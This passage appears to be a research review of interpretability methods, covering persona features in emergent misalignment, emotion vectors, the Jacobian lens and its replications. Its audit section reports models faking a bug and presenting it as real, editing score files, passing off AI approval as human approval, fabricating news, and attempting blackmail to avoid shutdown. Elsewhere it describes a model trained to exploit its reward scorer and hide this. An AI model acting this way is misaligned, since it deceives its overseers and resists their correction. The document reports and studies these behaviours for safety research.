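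The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. It became clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment at that point. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, but the team had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features. A model trained to cheat on coding problems is a more independent test. It scored 0% on the 44 questions, but the feature was more active than before, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

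The explanation is weakest at connecting features to particular kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Each fine-tuned model showed a mixture of misbehaviour that no single feature reproduced. Wang and colleagues write that understanding how these features interact with each other, the input and the output may require studying circuits.

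It is also unclear whether the persona features cause the change or merely describe a model that has already changed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions before the model is fine-tuned to misbehave, and by comparing interventions on them with interventions on the same number of random directions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The team also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

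*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival account, in which fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. It also proposes an experiment that could distinguish between the two accounts. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful examples while training it to answer questionnaires as many different characters, in the same way it did before. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, this would show that a model can shift towards a bad character without losing its ability to keep characters apart.

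### Emotion concepts and preferences

In the persona study, the researchers let the data suggest which features to examine. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, instead chose 171 emotion words in advance and looked for each one in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The team averaged the model's activations over each set of stories, starting from the 50th token, and calculated

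emotion vector = average for this emotion − average over all emotions.

They also removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text, since these had sometimes influenced the results.

A vector made this way might only detect emotional vocabulary. To check, the team wrote prompts in which only a number changed, such as the dose in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". The vectors' activity changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text, including the emotions of fictional characters, rather than a lasting mood of the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

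They wanted to explain how the model chose between activities. They asked it to choose one activity from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities, then converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74).

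For the intervention, the team split the activities into two groups of 32. They added an emotion vector on the words describing one group and left the other as a control. Steering with "blissful" raised the average score of the steered activities by 212 points, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead is chosen 77% of the time. Across 35 vectors, the more strongly a vector had correlated with preference beforehand, the more steering with it changed the scores (r = 0.85).

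Without the control group, the results could have reflected a general change in how the model answers questions. Both groups appeared in the same comparisons, and the activities with the added vector moved up or down relative to the others. The 35 vectors also act as controls for one another, because simply adding a large vector would not produce effects in the predicted order.

How the emotion vector affects the choice is much less clear. The vector might make the model favour an activity, or it might change how the model interprets the description, so that a neutral task seems hostile. The steering was also strong, at half the typical length of the activation vector, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much ordinary variation in these signals contributes to ordinary choices.

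Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors affect how often the model uses blackmail, cheats on tasks or flatters users. Researchers can't predict such effects from a label alone, since only one of the similar-looking desperation features in Claude Haiku 4.5 led to blackmail.

### Reading the words a model might say

Both studies needed a separate procedure to find each feature or work out its meaning. In July 2026, Anthropic published a less laborious method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens gives a vector for every token in the model's vocabulary.

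A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. The J-lens uses the average Jacobian from the residual stream at layer ℓ to the stream at the final layer:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position t and every position t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h, the researcher multiplies it by J(ℓ) and converts the result to token probabilities as the model does at its last layer. The top tokens are those that the activation generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Averaging is essential because a signal for spiders may push the model towards "8" in a question about legs, but across many texts its more consistent effect is to make "spider" more likely.

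The paper compares the content of these readouts to a global workspace. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that people can report and reason about information once the brain has made it available to many separate processes. The comparison is only about how models use information, and the paper takes no position on whether they have experiences.

Its main experiments swap one word's vector for another's. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap gives it 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and changes nothing else. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't mention spiders, but "spider" appears in the readout at intermediate layers. Swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

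The "spider" vector might work only because it already contains some of the answer, "8". In that case, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the concept took effect clearly earlier, so the model appears to use the concept before it has the answer.

A second control used vectors found without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that involve the same concept. The team split each vector into the part that a few J-lens vectors could reproduce and the remainder, which held most of the variance. They tested both parts on two tasks. In the first, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. In the second, it had to answer two-step questions like the one about spiders.

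| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers | New answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The part that J-lens vectors reproduce | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows that even the small effect of the remainder depends mostly on later layers writing the concept back into the form that the lens reads. This is stronger evidence than steering with a lens vector alone would provide, because the original concept was found without using the lens.

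The paper also shows limits to the explanation. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" made the model call the language French and name Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So a word can appear in the readout without having any role in the task. The model can also use information that does not appear in the readout. It needs to keep track of line length to break lines at the right place, but numbers appeared only when a question called for the length.

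The authors say they have not identified the mechanism that selects which concepts enter this workspace. The explanation also does not show which parts of the network then use those concepts. The method lists active words without showing how they relate to one another, and it has no single vector for a concept that takes several tokens to name, such as "prompt injection".

### Corrections to the lens

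Anthropic asked Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind to review the work publicly. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda accepts that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives useful, imperfect access to it. A replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, with the lens fitted on only 25 short prompts, reproduced several of the main results. The poetry and arithmetic experiments did not replicate, possibly because of mistakes or because the model is weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so this control did not support Anthropic's interpretation as it had in the original work. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs, such as France and Paris, that are closely related inside the model.

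*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that J-Lens did worse than the older logit lens at every layer. The logit lens treats an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer. Fitting J-Lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 gave much the same result. GPT-2 is far smaller than the models in Anthropic's paper, so the result shows a limit on where the method works more than it contradicts the original findings.

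Other researchers have improved the calculation. In Anthropic's paper, the readouts were mostly meaningless in the first third of the network. Either the early layers contain nothing of this kind, or the lens can't read it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* supports the second explanation. The R-lens changes how gradients pass through normalisation and MLPs, much as RelP does when estimating the effects of neurons, so that errors build up less from layer to layer. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", "Japan" appears in the R-lens readout at layer 2 but in the J-lens readout only at layer 14. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction in nearly all the models. The R-lens did not improve readouts in the smallest models.

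Anthropic's notes from October 2026 describe a further version, the J++ lens, designed for texts in which some positions give very noisy gradients that spoil a simple average. It sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each and learns how to weight them, which mostly means discarding the bad clusters. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. A word's absence from an early J-lens readout is therefore weak evidence that the model had not yet computed the concept.

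### Investigating a fabricated bug

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested it for unwanted behaviour. In one case described in the workspace paper, the model had to find a bug in the core of an operating system and failed. It then decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. The investigators applied the J-lens to the transcript. The word "panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared on the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. "Fake" then stayed prominent while the model wavered between planting the bug and making one more honest attempt.

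Three other cases from the same audit followed a similar pattern. When the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, the readout included "manipulation". When it silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value, the readout included "secret". When it had a second AI agent approve an action and passed this off as human approval, the readout included "fake" and "fraud".

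These readouts are evidence against the innocent explanation that the model mistook its own inserted bug for a real one, but they don't establish why it inserted the bug. The investigators didn't report removing "panic" or "fake" and rerunning the model from the same point, so they haven't shown that either signal affected the decision. As with "Spanish", a word can be present without affecting what the model does next. Programmers also use fake data for legitimate tests, so a reader needs to know how often "fake" appears in harmless coding work before treating it as a sign of deceit.

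Anthropic did intervene in the blackmail scenario, in which Sonnet 4.5 read about an executive's affair and its own planned shutdown. The readout contained words such as "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". After the team removed the vectors for about 30 words related to testing and fiction, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model still refused on ethical grounds in most runs.

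Removing the vector for a word like "test" could change the model's behaviour in two ways. The obvious explanation is that the model no longer recognises the test, but Nanda points out that it also becomes less likely to write the word. Because the model reasons in writing before it acts, the missing word could itself change what follows. Blocking the same words only in the output, while leaving the internal vectors alone, could separate the two effects. If blackmail rose just as much, the original experiment would provide little evidence about silent recognition.

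Another experiment in the workspace paper comes closer to a causal account of dishonesty about fabricated bugs, though in a different model. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to write honest reflections when someone interrupted a task with a question about its principles. They then placed it in 27 transcripts where an agent had already faked a bug, and asked for a progress report without that interruption. On a scale where 0 is an open admission and 1 is presenting the bug as real, the training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25, so the improvement depended on those representations. This explains why the training worked, but it doesn't explain why an agent fakes a bug in the first place.

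Nanda concludes that the lens is better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. The best example is from an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, in which a tester returned invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported different news that it had made up itself. The lens's readout on the search results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, meaning text planted to manipulate it. Nanda would not have thought of that explanation from the transcript alone.

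### How complete must an explanation be?

All these investigations began with behaviour that someone had already noticed. Wang and colleagues say this made their task relatively easy. They had questions that reliably produced the misbehaviour, an automatic grader to recognise it, and a copy of the model from just before a short period of training. A developer checking a new model for unknown problems may have none of these.

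The best reason to aim for full reverse engineering is that someone who knows how a mechanism works can predict failures nobody has seen. OpenAI's sparse-circuits team, for example, used its account of bracket counting to predict two kinds of error. A description of the whole network could also reveal mechanisms nobody thought to look for. Most neurons in ordinary models once looked polysemantic, but Goodfire's evidence that many have a single main role makes such a description seem less hopeless.

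Supporters also argue that nobody can judge the value of basic understanding in advance. A commenter on Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks how well Newton or Darwin could have predicted the effects of their theories before inventing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that methods that look inside a model are at a disadvantage on practical tasks against methods that don't, because looking inside takes extra work. If researchers keep only the methods that do best on these tasks, they may discard the ones that produce understanding.

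The main objection is that these explanations are hard to scale to large models. Researchers have not fully explained even ARC's 432-weight network, and OpenAI's sparse models cost far more than ordinary models of the same ability. Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda once hoped for the most ambitious version of the field and now thinks it is probably dead.

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today as stand-ins for the real goal. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these fail.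 It also allows curiosity-driven research, provided that researchers set a time limit and check the results on a proxy task. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited a case where simple steering did better than more complicated methods.

Partial explanations can be useful by this standard. The toxic persona feature gave a warning when 5% of the data was bad, even though nobody knows the circuit behind it. SAEs have a mixed record. In the MIB benchmark, their features were worse than a model's ordinary channels at locating the variables of a known algorithm, but Wang and colleagues made faster progress with an SAE than with simpler ways of finding directions. An SAE may be most useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for, since a probe needs examples of the concept in advance.

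Several of Anthropic's 2026 tools instead translate activations directly into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that SAEs and attribution graphs have taught researchers a great deal, but that someone still has to interpret their complex outputs. A natural language autoencoder is trained to describe an activation in ordinary language well enough that the activation can be reconstructed from the description. The description can express whole relationships, which a list of single words can't. However, the method takes more compute than the J-lens, which needs one matrix multiplication per layer once fitted. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also objects that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description, so the system may describe thoughts that the model never had.

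The strongest case for such tools is that a developer has far more transcripts than anyone can trace by hand. A readout that takes little compute can pick out the few that deserve a closer look, and investigators can then test their suspicions with experiments. A tool used this way can miss many things and still be worth using if it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

Experiments with planted problems could help to decide between these aims. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this from users. They then tested whether teams with different kinds of access could discover the objective. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" for this model even on unrelated prompts, such as a multiplication question. It showed neither word for a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens showed neither for the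 trained model. But the researchers who counted these two words already knew the hidden objective. A fair test would give investigators several models, only some with a planted problem, and would not tell them which words to look for.

The contest should give every team the same time and computing power, and include one team that can only talk to the models. If that team found as many problems as the others, the extra work of looking inside the models would be hard to justify for this purpose. If teams using lenses and SAEs found problems that questioning missed, with few false alarms, that would favour partial explanations. Full reverse engineering would need to do more, such as predict a failure on an untried kind of input in a model large enough to be useful. It would also need to take less time and computing power relative to the size of the model, because even a perfect method can't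 help if researchers can't finish explaining one model before the next is released.
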